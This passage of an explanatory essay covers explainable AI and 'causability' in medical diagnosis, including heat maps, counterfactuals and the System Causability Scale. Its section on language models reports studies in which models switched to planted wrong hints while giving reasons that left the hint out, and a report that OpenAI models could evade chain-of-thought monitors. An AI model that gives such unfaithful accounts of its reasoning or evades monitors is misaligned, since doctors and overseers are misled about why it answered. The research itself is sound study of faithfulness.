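A heat map, also called a saliency map, lays colours over an image to show how much each pixel or group of pixels contributed to the output. Colouring LIME's patches by weight produces a heat map. Gradient methods instead use the network's internal workings to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and colour the pixels with the largest effect.

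*Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023) reports that different techniques often produce divergent heat maps for the same image. The maps can differ even when every technique has worked correctly. Suppose the thyroid tool's output reaches its maximum once an image contains ten specks, and this nodule has thirty. Dimming one speck slightly changes nothing, so a gradient map leaves the specks uncoloured. Covering all of them makes the output drop sharply, so a map based on covering patches colours them bright red. The first map shows the effect of changing a speck slightly, and the second shows the effect of hiding the specks. Plass and colleagues point out that people outside the field often cannot tell which technique produced a map.

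Even methods that both work by hiding patches can disagree. SHAP, which Di Martino and Delmastro consider probably the state of the art, adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. In the two-patch example, starting from the copy with both patches grey, the specks add 0.30 if they come first and 0.60 if they come second, which averages 0.45. The edge averages 0.15. For the same tool and image, LIME gave 0.50 for the specks and 0.20 for the edge.

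Heat maps are most useful when they highlight something plainly irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor, but 25 did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. If the thyroid tool's map highlighted the hospital's logo on the scan, the endocrinologist would know at once that something was wrong.

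The map is harder to interpret when it highlights the specks, where she would have looked herself. It shows that those pixels affected the output, but a model that distinguishes calcium from colloid could produce the same map as one that reacts to anything bright. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about LIME and SHAP, which highlight influential features without revealing the associations a model has learned. Plass and colleagues worry that ambiguous explanations encourage confirmation bias, and a plausible patch of red over a suspicious region seems likely to do that.

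A heat map is also poor at showing influences that have no particular location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The presence or absence of patches cannot explain this classification because the sepia is everywhere. If the thyroid tool relied on a scanner's grain, its map might show only faint colour spread over the whole image. Plass and colleagues list other hidden variables that can mislead models in pathology, including the patient's age and the date the laboratory prepared the slide.

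### What would have changed the output

A what-if explanation, or counterfactual, describes how the output would have changed if part of the input had been different. For example, the tool would not have flagged this nodule if the nodule had contained three fewer specks.

Di Martino and Delmastro describe the usual way to compute one, which comes from Wachter and colleagues. The method looks for an altered case x* that is as close as possible to the real case x but gets a different label:

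minimise d(x, x*) subject to f(x*) = "not suspicious".

For a neural network, a program can calculate which small changes to the input would lower the suspicion score fastest. It applies them gradually while penalising distance from the original, and keeps the nearest altered case that the network no longer flags.

Which change counts as the smallest that would remove the flag depends on the distance measure d. Suppose the flag would disappear if the nodule had three fewer specks or were two millimetres shorter. Medicine has no standard way to convert specks into millimetres, so the designer has to choose one, and that choice determines which change is smaller. An endocrinologist who sees only "three fewer specks" will not learn that the reduction in height would also have removed the flag.

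With images, the smallest change that removes the flag may be a faint scatter of altered pixels that no doctor could see. This is a counterfactual for the model, but the doctor can't use it. Di Martino and Delmastro describe one remedy, which is to steer the search towards typical examples of the other class so that the altered case is recognisable to a person.

A what-if explanation describes how the tool behaves, but readers can easily mistake it for a statement about the patient. For example, one can test the claim "Without the specks, the tool would not have flagged the nodule" by running the tool again on an edited image. This claim does not imply that the nodule would be benign without the specks, which is a claim about the disease that querying the tool cannot establish.

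### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose without any of these methods. But it generates the explanation by predicting text, as it does all its output, so the explanation is not guaranteed to describe the computation that produced the answer. The same is true of chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer, although this text can at least influence the answer because it becomes part of the model's input.

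Researchers cannot simply read a model's computation, so they test its explanations by changing the question and checking whether the stated reasons account for the change in the answer. Afolabi and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Each model answered every question once as written and once with an extra line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, and had to explain its reasoning in two to four sentences.

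| Model | Correct without hint | Correct with wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The models' following the hint is not very surprising, since the prompt presented it as fact. It is worse that ChatGPT and Gemini supported the wrong answers with medical arguments that left out the hint, though the researchers searched for mentions automatically and may have missed subtle ones. In a clinic, the hint might be a referral letter that says "probably cancer". If a model agrees with the letter but cites only the specks, the endocrinologist will think she has two independent opinions when she has one. Grading the medical argument would not reveal this because, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in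 large language models* (2026) points out, a model can give complete and correct reasons that did not cause its answer.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested the stated reasons by deletion. A model had to quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer, which the researchers take as a sign that many steps were rationalisations. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six mostly small or older models and 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23% of the time (21% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models can reach correct answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards.

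An answer that stays the same after a deletion may still have been partly based on the deleted text. One exam question describes a baby with recurrent infections, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells. A doctor might use all three findings to diagnose Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder, and still make the same diagnosis with the infections blacked out, because the other two are enough. Easy questions may contain more clues than necessary, which would also explain why correct answers survived more deletions. The hint experiment is stronger evidence because it showed that the added line changed the answers.

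*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used hints to test 12 reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. The hints included a Stanford professor's supposed opinion and a claim that the model had chosen the suggested option before. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong option the hint suggested. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. For hints about a supposed earlier answer, the rate was 35.5%.

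These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% overall. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, while *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found 59%. Chen and colleagues, whose types of hint Young borrowed, found 39%. Chua and Evans also found a rate of 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training, so the training does seem to help. Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without them, even in models trained to reason.

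Which text the professional sees also matters. Using a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A lawyer whose software displays only the final answer would usually not find out that an opposing party's claim somewhere in the file had changed the answer.

Developers also rely on a model's stated reasoning, which they search with automated monitors for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. It said keeping the reasoning monitorable remains a core goal. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous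 models. Monitorability is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a monitor needs only enough clues to detect misbehaviour, whereas a doctor wants to know what produced a particular answer. If even monitorability is declining, she has little basis for treating the stated reasoning as a full account.

An unfaithful reason can still be a good one. If a model writes that the specks look like calcium, the endocrinologist can check the image. If she agrees, the specks count in favour of a biopsy whether or not they influenced the model. But she should not assume that the model will flag the next nodule with specks like these, or that it would not have flagged this one without them.

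## What causability means and how it differs from explainability

Holzinger and colleagues defined *causability* in 2019 as the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert a specified level of causal understanding, effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily, in a specified context of use. The quality of an explanation therefore depends partly on who receives it. An explanation that satisfies the engineer who built the thyroid tool may leave the endocrinologist no better informed.

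### A definition modelled on usability

The definition of causability follows the wording of the definition of usability in ISO 9241-11, an international standard. The standard defines usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals with a product effectively, efficiently and to their satisfaction in a particular context. Holzinger and colleagues replace the product with an explanation, the users with a human expert, and the goals with causal understanding. They want causability to measure the quality of explanations as usability measures the quality of use.

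They mean the kind of explanation doctors give each other when reporting on a patient, not what a teacher tells a student or what philosophers of science would count as a full explanation. A colleague's explanation can be short because it skips what both doctors already know, so it may be useless to someone without that knowledge.

The definition does not specify who sets the level of understanding or in what units it is measured. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose defining understanding by what a person who understands something is able to do. A hospital using this approach could require that an endocrinologist who has read the explanation be able to predict whether the tool would flag a similar nodule without specks, or to name a test that would show the flag to be wrong.

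Efficiency means that the explanation takes the expert as little time and effort as possible, and satisfaction is how satisfactory the expert finds it for making a decision. In usability research, effectiveness concerns whether users achieve their goals, but Holzinger and colleagues define it as whether the explanation describes the statement in adequate detail, and a detailed explanation can still be wrong.

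### Two models of the same nodule

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, give a formal sketch of the idea. A person or a machine makes a statement *s* about a fact that nobody has observed directly, such as whether a nodule is malignant:

s = f(r, k, c)

Here *r* is the representations of the case, *k* is existing knowledge, and *c* is the context. For the endocrinologist, *r* is what she sees on the ultrasound screen, *k* is her training and experience, including things she could not put into words, and *c* is the clinic she works in. For the tool, *r* is an array of pixel values, *k* is whatever its algorithm contains, and *c* is the computer system it runs on.

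The formula is too general for calculations, but it helps identify the source of a disagreement. If she sees a cyst and the tool flags a suspicious nodule, they may have had different representations, because she moved the probe and watched the nodule from several angles while the tool received one still image. They may also have drawn on different knowledge, or the hospital may be running the tool on a system that the tool's developers never tested.

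Each statement is based on a model of the ground truth, m_h for the human and m_m for the machine. Ideally, both models would match the ground truth and therefore each other, so the two statements would agree. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller see two obstacles: the ground truth is not always well defined, especially in diagnosis, and human models often describe causal mechanisms, whereas successful machine models typically use correlation, similarity and distance.

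In this notation, explainability concerns only r_m and m_m. Causability also involves m_h, because the expert has to understand the explanation in terms of her own model. So to measure the causability of an explanation of a machine's statement, either the machine's model must be causal or someone must define a mapping between m_m and m_h. (The paper prints m_h in the first of these options, but adds that most machine-learning algorithms do not meet it, so it evidently means the machine's model.)

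Holzinger later described such a mapping as identifying similar areas in two completely different maps. He cites a Toronto group that trained a neural network on 840,000 tiles of tissue images. The network condensed each tile into 512 numbers, and some of these features correlated with structures that pathologists already had names for.

This is a promising start, but it supplies vocabulary more than causal structure. Suppose one of the thyroid tool's internal numbers rises whenever an image contains bright specks, so the developer labels it "specks". The endocrinologist can now read part of the tool's model. But her model includes a cause for the specks, either calcium or colloid, while the tool's model has a number that tends to accompany specks and raises a score. A mapping could carry over the causal relations only if something in the tool's model corresponded to the difference between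 calcium and colloid, and the model may contain no such thing. Holzinger himself calls mapping necessary but not sufficient, because understanding also depends on what the expert already knows and expects.

### What a liver pathologist knows

To show what a human model contains, Holzinger and colleagues asked an experienced pathologist to explain a diagnosis from a liver biopsy. The diagnosis was steatohepatitis, an inflamed fatty liver, with mild scarring that partly formed a "chicken wire" pattern. According to the report, the tissue looked like the alcoholic form of the disease. The report ended with the question "History of alcohol abuse?"

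The pathologist listed about a dozen findings he considered relevant. Fatty change affected an estimated 30% of the tissue. Cells towards the centre of the lobules, the small units that make up the liver, had ballooned and contained Mallory-Denk bodies, which are clumps of damaged protein. White blood cells surrounded most of the ballooned cells. The lobules had kept their normal structure.

He then described how he examines any liver sample, first with the naked eye, then at low magnification, then at higher. His account covers dozens of features and their possible values. For instance, the layer of liver cells that borders the portal tracts may be preserved, partly destroyed, mostly destroyed or absent. Holzinger and colleagues warn that even this list is far less complete than a textbook.

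Hardly any item on either list describes a causal relation. The pathologist's written explanation resembles a heat map in words. Another pathologist can understand the causes from it because she supplies the missing links herself. Alcohol injures liver cells, the injured cells swell and accumulate damaged protein, white blood cells gather around them, and scar tissue forms a mesh between the cells. Holzinger and colleagues say that the features contribute to the diagnosis through weights and causal relations that an expert learns through training and experience, but they do not spell out these relations.

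The pathologist's model also covers things that a heat map handles badly. Preserved architecture is evidence against cirrhosis, but a heat map has no abnormal patch to colour red. Some causes are also not on the slide. Obesity and diabetes can produce much the same picture as alcohol, so the pathologist uses the report to ask about the patient's drinking.

He produced his account after making the diagnosis, a weakness it shares with the explanations that language models give. Holzinger and colleagues concede that experts sometimes cannot explain their decisions. But they say that one can always measure the causability of an explanation of a human statement, because it refers to a human model by definition. A pathologist might recognise the disease at a glance and then assemble the textbook findings. His explanation would refer to a human model, and a colleague could learn a lot from it, even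 if it did not describe how he reached the diagnosis.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, and Holzinger and colleagues want methods for measuring causability at each one. These levels are plausibly what the "specified level" in the definition could refer to.

*Association*, written P(y | x), is how likely y is when one sees x. For example, a pathologist might ask what ballooned cells indicate about the disease. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) reports Pearl's view that conventional AI for classification and prediction has not got beyond association.

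*Intervention*, written P(y | do(x), z), is the probability of y if someone brings x about in cases with characteristics z. This can differ sharply from association. In an invented example, 100 patients have mild liver inflammation, of whom 90% will recover, and 100 have severe inflammation, of whom 40% will. Of the mild cases, 80 take a drug that has no effect, while only 20 of the severe cases do.

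| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases that recovered | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Severe cases that recovered | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| All cases that recovered | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The association is strong, with 80% of patients who take the drug recovering, compared with 50% of those who do not take it. But 65% would recover whether a doctor gave the drug to everyone or to nobody. Using the drug as a positive predictor would make a model's predictions of recovery more accurate if it had no information on severity, but a doctor who prescribed the drug for that reason would be making a mistake.

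*Counterfactual* questions, written P(y_x | x′, y′), concern what would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ happened instead. Suppose a randomised trial finds that a drug raises recovery from 50% to 60%, and that one patient took it and recovered. The trial alone shows only that the probability that the drug cured him is between 17% and 83%. If the drug harms nobody, it cures 10 of every 60 patients who recover on it, and the other 50 would have recovered anyway. At the other extreme, it cures 50 of the 60 but stops 40 other patients from recovering. Both patterns produce the same trial result, so narrowing the range requires some knowledge of how the drug works.

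For the liver patient, the interventional question is whether the inflammation will subside if he stops drinking. The counterfactual question is whether he would have had the disease if he had never drunk. A doctor cannot answer either question from the slide alone, but one who also knows the mechanism and the patient's history can at least make an informed estimate.

### Understanding the output or the disease

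Holzinger and colleagues illustrate the three levels with questions about a patient. They ask what a feature on a slide indicates about a disease, whether a treatment will cure the patient, and whether the treatment was what cured him. But the definition refers to an explanation of a *statement*, and when the statement is a machine's output, one might expect the understanding to be of what caused that output. The definition does not specify whether "causal understanding" concerns the patient or the output.

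*Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, states that "XAI explains the model, not the world" (XAI is short for explainable AI). *From principles to practice*, on the governance of clinical AI, recommends that interfaces displaying SHAP values make this distinction clear to users.

One can ask questions at each of Pearl's levels about either the output or the disease:

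| Level | About the thyroid tool's output | About the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the tool tend to flag images with specks? | Do nodules with specks tend to be malignant? |
| Intervention | If someone erases the specks from an image, will the flag disappear? | If a surgeon removes the nodule, will the patient live longer? |
| Counterfactual | Would the tool have flagged this image without its specks? | Would this patient have come to harm if the surgeon had left the nodule alone? |

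Questions about the tool's output are much easier to answer than questions about the patient, because a developer can edit the image and run the tool again, but nobody can rerun a patient's illness with one thing changed. Answering one kind of question also doesn't answer the other. The specks in the image may have caused the tool to flag it, but they are at most an effect of the cancer.

The endocrinologist can therefore have one kind of understanding without the other. Suppose the developer shows her that the tool flagged the nodule because of the scanner's grain. She now knows what caused the output and that she can ignore the flag, but she has learned nothing about the nodule. Suppose instead that nobody has told her about the grain, and a biopsy finds cancer. She understands the disease well enough to explain how the cancer produced the calcium and the calcium produced the specks, and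 she may assume that the tool flagged the nodule because of them. If she does, she will trust the tool too much next time, because it was right by luck.

Other researchers have read the definition more narrowly. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, quote it and illustrate causability as a causal understanding of why certain features contributed to a prediction. *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (2024) collects several definitions, one of which mentions only the causal relationships between a model's inputs and its predictions. The explanation about the scanner's grain would have high causability under that definition but none under a definition about the disease. Anyone who reports a level of causability should therefore say what is being understood.

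### A property of a person?

It is also unclear what causability is a property of. In the abstract of their 2019 paper, Holzinger and colleagues call it "a property of a person, while explainability is a property of a system", and Holzinger later calls it a property of "human intelligence". But under the definition, causability measures what an explanation achieves, and elsewhere in the 2019 paper Holzinger and colleagues propose it as a measure of the explanation interface, the screen or dialogue through which the explanation reaches the expert.

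It makes more sense to treat causability as a relation between an explanation, its user, and the user's goals and context than as a property of the user alone. Whether a driver can read a road sign similarly depends on the lettering, her eyesight and the fog. A clearer explanation can raise causability for an endocrinologist, and causability can fall if a different reader receives the same explanation. The definition of usability already reflects this kind of relation, since it specifies the users, goals and context.

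The slogan probably means only that understanding happens in people, which is true. Taken literally, it would let a hospital blame its doctors' low causability when a badly designed screen fails. But if causability belonged to the explanation alone, a vendor could advertise a high score without saying which doctors achieved it or on what task.

### Explanations that fail

An explanation can be completely faithful to the computation and still have no causability. If the thyroid tool printed every multiplication it performed, in order, the endocrinologist would learn nothing from it. Holzinger and colleagues say that people can directly understand text and pictures of up to three dimensions, but not the higher-dimensional abstract spaces where neural networks do most of their computation.

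A convincing but false explanation is harder to classify. Suppose the tool flags the nodule because of scanner grain but displays the sentence "Bright specks suggest calcium deposits, which are common in thyroid cancer." The endocrinologist reads it in three seconds, finds it satisfactory, and can relate it to what she knows. But the specks in this patient are colloid, so the sentence gives the wrong reason for the flag and misleads her about the nodule.

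Whether this false explanation has causability depends on whether a person can "understand" something false. In ordinary usage, someone who thinks that the sun orbits the earth has a belief about the sunrise but does not understand it. By that standard, the explanation has no causability, even if the endocrinologist is satisfied with it. But the three criteria that Holzinger and colleagues list would not reveal this, because a false explanation can still be adequately detailed, easy to follow and satisfying. The definition needs an explicit requirement that the explanation be true. Otherwise, systems that are better at inventing plausible reasons will appear to have more causability.

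A true causal explanation can also suit one doctor but not another. An endocrinologist who reads "punctate echogenic foci without comet-tail artefact, suggesting psammomatous calcification" understands that the specks lack the trailing streaks typical of colloid and may be tiny calcium deposits of a kind that some thyroid cancers form. A general practitioner may recognise only the last word. She has to decide whether to refer the patient, and for that "the specks look more like calcium than colloid, which raises the risk of cancer" may be enough. Janiesch, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) similarly hold that what counts as a good explanation depends on goals, stakeholders and context.

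The two versions of the definition apply differently to a general practitioner because the 2019 paper on medicine refers to a "human expert", whereas *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* refers to a "user". The change to "user" extends the definition to patients and loan applicants, but it also makes it more important to state whose understanding is meant.

### Causality, interpretability and plausibility

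Carloni and colleagues distinguish causability from *causality*, the relation between causes and effects. Calcium produced specks on ultrasound screens before any doctor knew why, but causability exists only where someone has an explanation and understands it to some degree.

*Interpretability* has no settled meaning. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, it often means the capacity to bring out the meaning of an abstract concept. Holzinger calls results interpretable when the system classifies by features that a person can understand. By that standard, the rule "if the scan comes from machine B, flag the nodule" is interpretable. An endocrinologist who reads it will understand why a nodule was flagged, but the rule gives her no causal understanding of the disease.

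Chou and colleagues define interpretability as extracting information about the relationships a model has learned, and explainability as the ability to translate that information into language people can understand. Their definition of explainability therefore includes some of the human understanding that Holzinger and colleagues deliberately excluded from theirs in 2019. A system that produces only a list of pixels could be explainable under the 2019 definition, but Chou and colleagues also require that people can understand the explanation.

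*Plausibility* is how believable an explanation seems to its reader. The sentence about calcium is plausible even though it is false, while an endocrinologist may find it implausible when a developer correctly tells her that her tool has been responding to scanner grain. Plausible explanations are probably more satisfying, which is another reason not to infer causability from satisfaction.

### Counterfactuals as a route to causability

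Chou and colleagues reviewed what-if explanations as a way to achieve causability. They reason that people think in terms of cause and effect, and that imagining alternatives helps them make causal judgments. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if her income had been above $15,000. They compared 25 model-agnostic methods and found that only one, Recourse, was an attempt to use a causal framework like Pearl's. They concluded that the existing methods cannot promote causability and that their explanations offer spurious correlations instead of causal relationships.

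A causal framework can change the result of a what-if explanation. Suppose a tool flags patients whose weight in kilograms and systolic blood pressure add up to at least 240. One patient weighs 100 kg and has a blood pressure of 150, totalling 250. In an ordinary what-if explanation, only her weight changes, so she would have to lose just over 10 kg to avoid the flag. But losing weight also tends to lower blood pressure. If each kilogram lost takes one point off her blood pressure, she would need to lose just over 5 kg. Recourse treats the change as an intervention and traces its effects on the other variables. This requires a causal model of the patient, which is hard to learn from data, so the method's developers designed it to work with imperfect causal knowledge.

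Chou and colleagues' conclusion is too sweeping. "You would have avoided the flag at 89 kg and the same blood pressure" is a correct causal claim about the tool, which anyone can verify by entering the numbers. It is misleading only as advice about what will happen if the patient loses weight. Their criticism therefore holds if causability means understanding the world, but not if it means understanding why a model made a prediction, which is how they themselves illustrate the term. Carloni and colleagues reduce the risk of confusion by using different abbreviations for counterfactuals in Pearl's sense and what-if explanations.

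Chou and colleagues also list what a system needs to promote causability. It should rest on a formal theory of causality, give counterfactual explanations, adapt them to different users, let users ask questions such as what changes if the patient has a fever, and present its explanations in meaningful terms, for instance as stories. They recommend stories partly because these make a system more believable, but that argument is doubtful because a story can also make a false explanation more believable.

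Carloni and colleagues reviewed 51 publications on causality and explainable AI and found three views of how the fields relate. Some researchers see the lack of causality as a major flaw in current explanations. Others use explanations to find causal hypotheses worth testing. For example, a heat map that keeps highlighting the rim of malignant nodules might lead researchers to study the rim in the laboratory. Carloni and colleagues side with a third group, which holds that explanations should be based on causal models.

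### When causal information makes decisions worse

Chou and colleagues cite an experiment in which causal information sometimes led to worse decisions, even though better causal understanding ought to improve them. In *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020), people recruited online gave advice to fictional characters. One question was what single thing would best help a new student avoid gaining weight. The researchers counted "maintain a healthy diet" as correct because it was the most direct cause of weight change. Some participants also saw a text or a diagram showing what affects body weight. Another question was how a man with type 2 diabetes could keep his blood sugar under control on an evening out with friends.

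| Question and participants | Correct with no causal information | Correct with text | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (1,718 people) | 88.8% | 82.7% | 80.1% |
| Diabetes (559 people without type 2 diabetes) | 69.9% | – | 86.6% |
| Diabetes (23 people with type 2 diabetes) | 61.5% | – | 50.0% |

The researchers suggest that causal information helps people in unfamiliar domains and hinders them in familiar ones, where they have to reconcile it with what they already believe. A further experiment with new participants reproduced the main results and also measured confidence. The diagram lowered the share of very confident participants from 83% to 70% on the weight question, and raised it from 42% to 69% on the diabetes question among people without diabetes.

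The evidence that experience causes the harm is weaker than it looks. The fall among people with diabetes was not statistically significant, and it comes from groups of 13 and 10 people. The result on the weight question may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the information listed several causes of weight change and so made a second answer look reasonable. Many of those who got the question wrong after seeing the causal information chose a 30-minute walk every weekend, which rose from 9.1% of answers to 14.5%.

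Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, again found lower accuracy with causal information. They gave 337 people four questions about health and personal finance. Participants answered 61.6% correctly without causal information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram. This is not an independent replication, because Kleinberg also worked on the earlier study. The new study also asked people to explain their reasoning, and many brought in their own preferences and ideas about what was feasible. Those who saw text did worse when it partly matched their beliefs and better when it did not match them at all. Those who saw a diagram did better when they relied on it alone.

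Neither study involved professionals or explanations of an AI output, and an endocrinologist knows far more about thyroids than most people know about dieting. But an explanation of a flag will usually overlap with what she knows without matching it completely, and that is the situation in which these participants struggled. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite research in which people made better decisions when shown only the relevant part of a causal model, and worse decisions when given extra information. So adding causes to an explanation does not necessarily increase its causability, and a developer who adds a full causal diagram to the thyroid tool should test whether doctors decide better with it.

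### The term in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the term "causability", often through the System Causability Scale (SCS), a ten-item questionnaire. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) used the scale in separate studies of experts and laypeople, with explanations expressed in human concepts. Laypeople who saw the model's explanations agreed more that explanations helped them understand causality than laypeople who saw none, though the differences between groups were small. Experts' answers were about the same as those of laypeople who saw no model explanations. These results are hard to interpret because "causality" in the questionnaire item could refer to the model or to the disease.

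Karimi (2026), in *Position*, leaves out the human side and argues that explainable AI is really about causality. He treats questions about data, models and decisions as causal, and claims to prove that causal models are both necessary and sufficient for explainable AI. If he is right, developers should focus on discovering causal models, and most of the 25 methods that Chou and colleagues compared had the wrong starting point. But a correct causal model of thyroid cancer might have 200 variables, and a general practitioner with a ten-minute appointment would still need someone to pick out the two or three that matter for her patient.

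## How causability is measured

The main instrument for measuring causability is a questionnaire, the System Causability Scale (SCS). Holzinger and colleagues designed it to show quickly whether an explanation, or the interface that presents it, suits its purpose. They based it on the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke devised in 1986 and researchers now use for all kinds of products. Both scales have ten statements, which users rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

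### One doctor and a heart-risk tool

To illustrate the SCS, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's risk of coronary artery disease over ten years. The tool uses seven facts: sex, age, smoking, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, and whether the patient takes treatment for high blood pressure. These are the ten statements, in paraphrase, with the doctor's ratings:

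| | Statement | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data included all relevant known causal factors in enough detail | 3 |
| 2 | I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| 3 | I could change the level of detail | 5 |
| 4 | I needed no support to understand the explanations | 5 |
| 5 | The explanations helped me understand causality | 5 |
| 6 | I could use the explanations with what I already know | 3 |
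| 7 | I found no inconsistencies between explanations | 5 |
| 8 | Most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations | 3 |
| 9 | I needed no further references, such as medical guidelines | 4 |
| 10 | I received the explanations promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The ratings add up to 43, and dividing that sum by 50 gives a score of 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.2, because every statement earns at least one point, although *APOLLO* (2024), which used the SCS to rate warnings about phishing emails, describes the range as 0 to 1. A user who is neutral about every statement scores 0.6.

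It is hard to say whether an SCS score of 0.86 is good, because the scale has no benchmark. For the SUS, researchers have collected enough results to know that 68 out of 100 is about average.

The 5 for understanding causality is also puzzling, because the Framingham tool makes predictions and contains no causal model. A widely used version gives a patient on blood pressure drugs a higher risk than an untreated patient with the same blood pressure. Someone who thought the drugs caused the higher risk might stop them. The more likely reason is that the treated patients had higher blood pressure before treatment. Doctors know this from their training, so the 5 may reflect what this doctor already understood rather than anything the tool explained.

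### What a high score can hide

Only statement 5 is directly about whether the user understood causality. Statement 1 mentions causal factors, but it concerns whether they were in the data. A doctor who strongly disagreed with statement 5 and strongly agreed with the other nine would score 46 out of 50, or 0.92. That is higher than the Framingham tool's score, even though she reported that the explanations did not help her understand causality.

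Some researchers use only part of the scale. *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations* assessed the explainability of a web tool that predicts the course of tongue cancer and reported it using statements 2 and 8, neither of which mentions causes.

A user can also be wrong about her own understanding. The endocrinologist who believes the false sentence about specks and calcium would sincerely agree with statement 5, and probably with statements 2, 4 and 6. The questionnaire doesn't check her answers against how the tool works.

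The wording makes high scores easier to get. In the SUS, positive statements alternate with negative ones, such as that the system was unnecessarily complex. *Freehand Sketching for End-User Programming of Robot Swarms* (2026) gives the scoring formula, where r is the rating of each statement:

SUS = 2.5 × [Σ(r − 1) over odd statements + Σ(5 − r) over even statements].

On the System Usability Scale, someone who ticks "agree" for all ten items without reading them scores 50 out of 100, because half the items are worded negatively and the answers cancel out. On the System Causability Scale (SCS), agreement always counts in favour of the explanation, so the same person scores 0.8 out of 1.

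Adding up the ratings also assumes that each step on the scale is equally large. Suppose one explanation gets ten 4s and another gets five 5s and five 3s. Both score 0.8. But if the step from "neutral" to "agree" means more to users than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", the first explanation is better. Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the answers have an order but not necessarily equal intervals. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a checklist for clinical AI, recommends analysing such ratings as categories. It asks clinicians to rate separate attributes of an explanation, such as whether it is coherent and whether they can act on it, and warns that a total across them gives only an overall impression of usability. The SCS also combines ratings of quite different things. If a doctor got her explanation quickly but did not understand it,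 an average of the two ratings is not much use to anyone who wants to fix the problem.

The individual answers can be more useful than the total. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* gave domain experts an adapted SCS after each round of work with an AI agent, then used their answers to ask detailed follow-up questions. Similarly, if an endocrinologist using the thyroid tool disagrees with statement 7, the hospital could ask her which explanations contradicted each other.

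### Whether anyone has validated the scale

To validate a questionnaire, researchers test its reliability, meaning whether people answer consistently and whether statements meant to measure the same thing receive similar answers. They use factor analysis to find which answers rise and fall together, which helps show whether the statements measure one thing or several. They also need to compare the scores with something outside the questionnaire, such as how well people perform.

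No later study appears to have done this for the SCS. Holzinger and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they were working on an evaluation study in medicine. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) still described the SCS's validation as limited to one small medical pilot, and said that scales adapted from older ones, including the SCS, rely on the originals for their validity. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) cautions that the SUS and SCS both put brevity ahead of "absolute validity".

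The SUS started out much the same way. According to HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), Brooke's original paper reported no test of reliability, factor structure or validity. Other researchers tested the scale later. One factor analysis found that the SUS measures two things, usability and how easy a system is to learn, and *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale* examined the question again. These results cannot be carried over to the SCS, because its statements are different.

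The closest thing to a validation is an Italian translation. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, asked 15 experts whether each statement was necessary. They calculated a ratio for each one,

(n − N/2) / (N/2),

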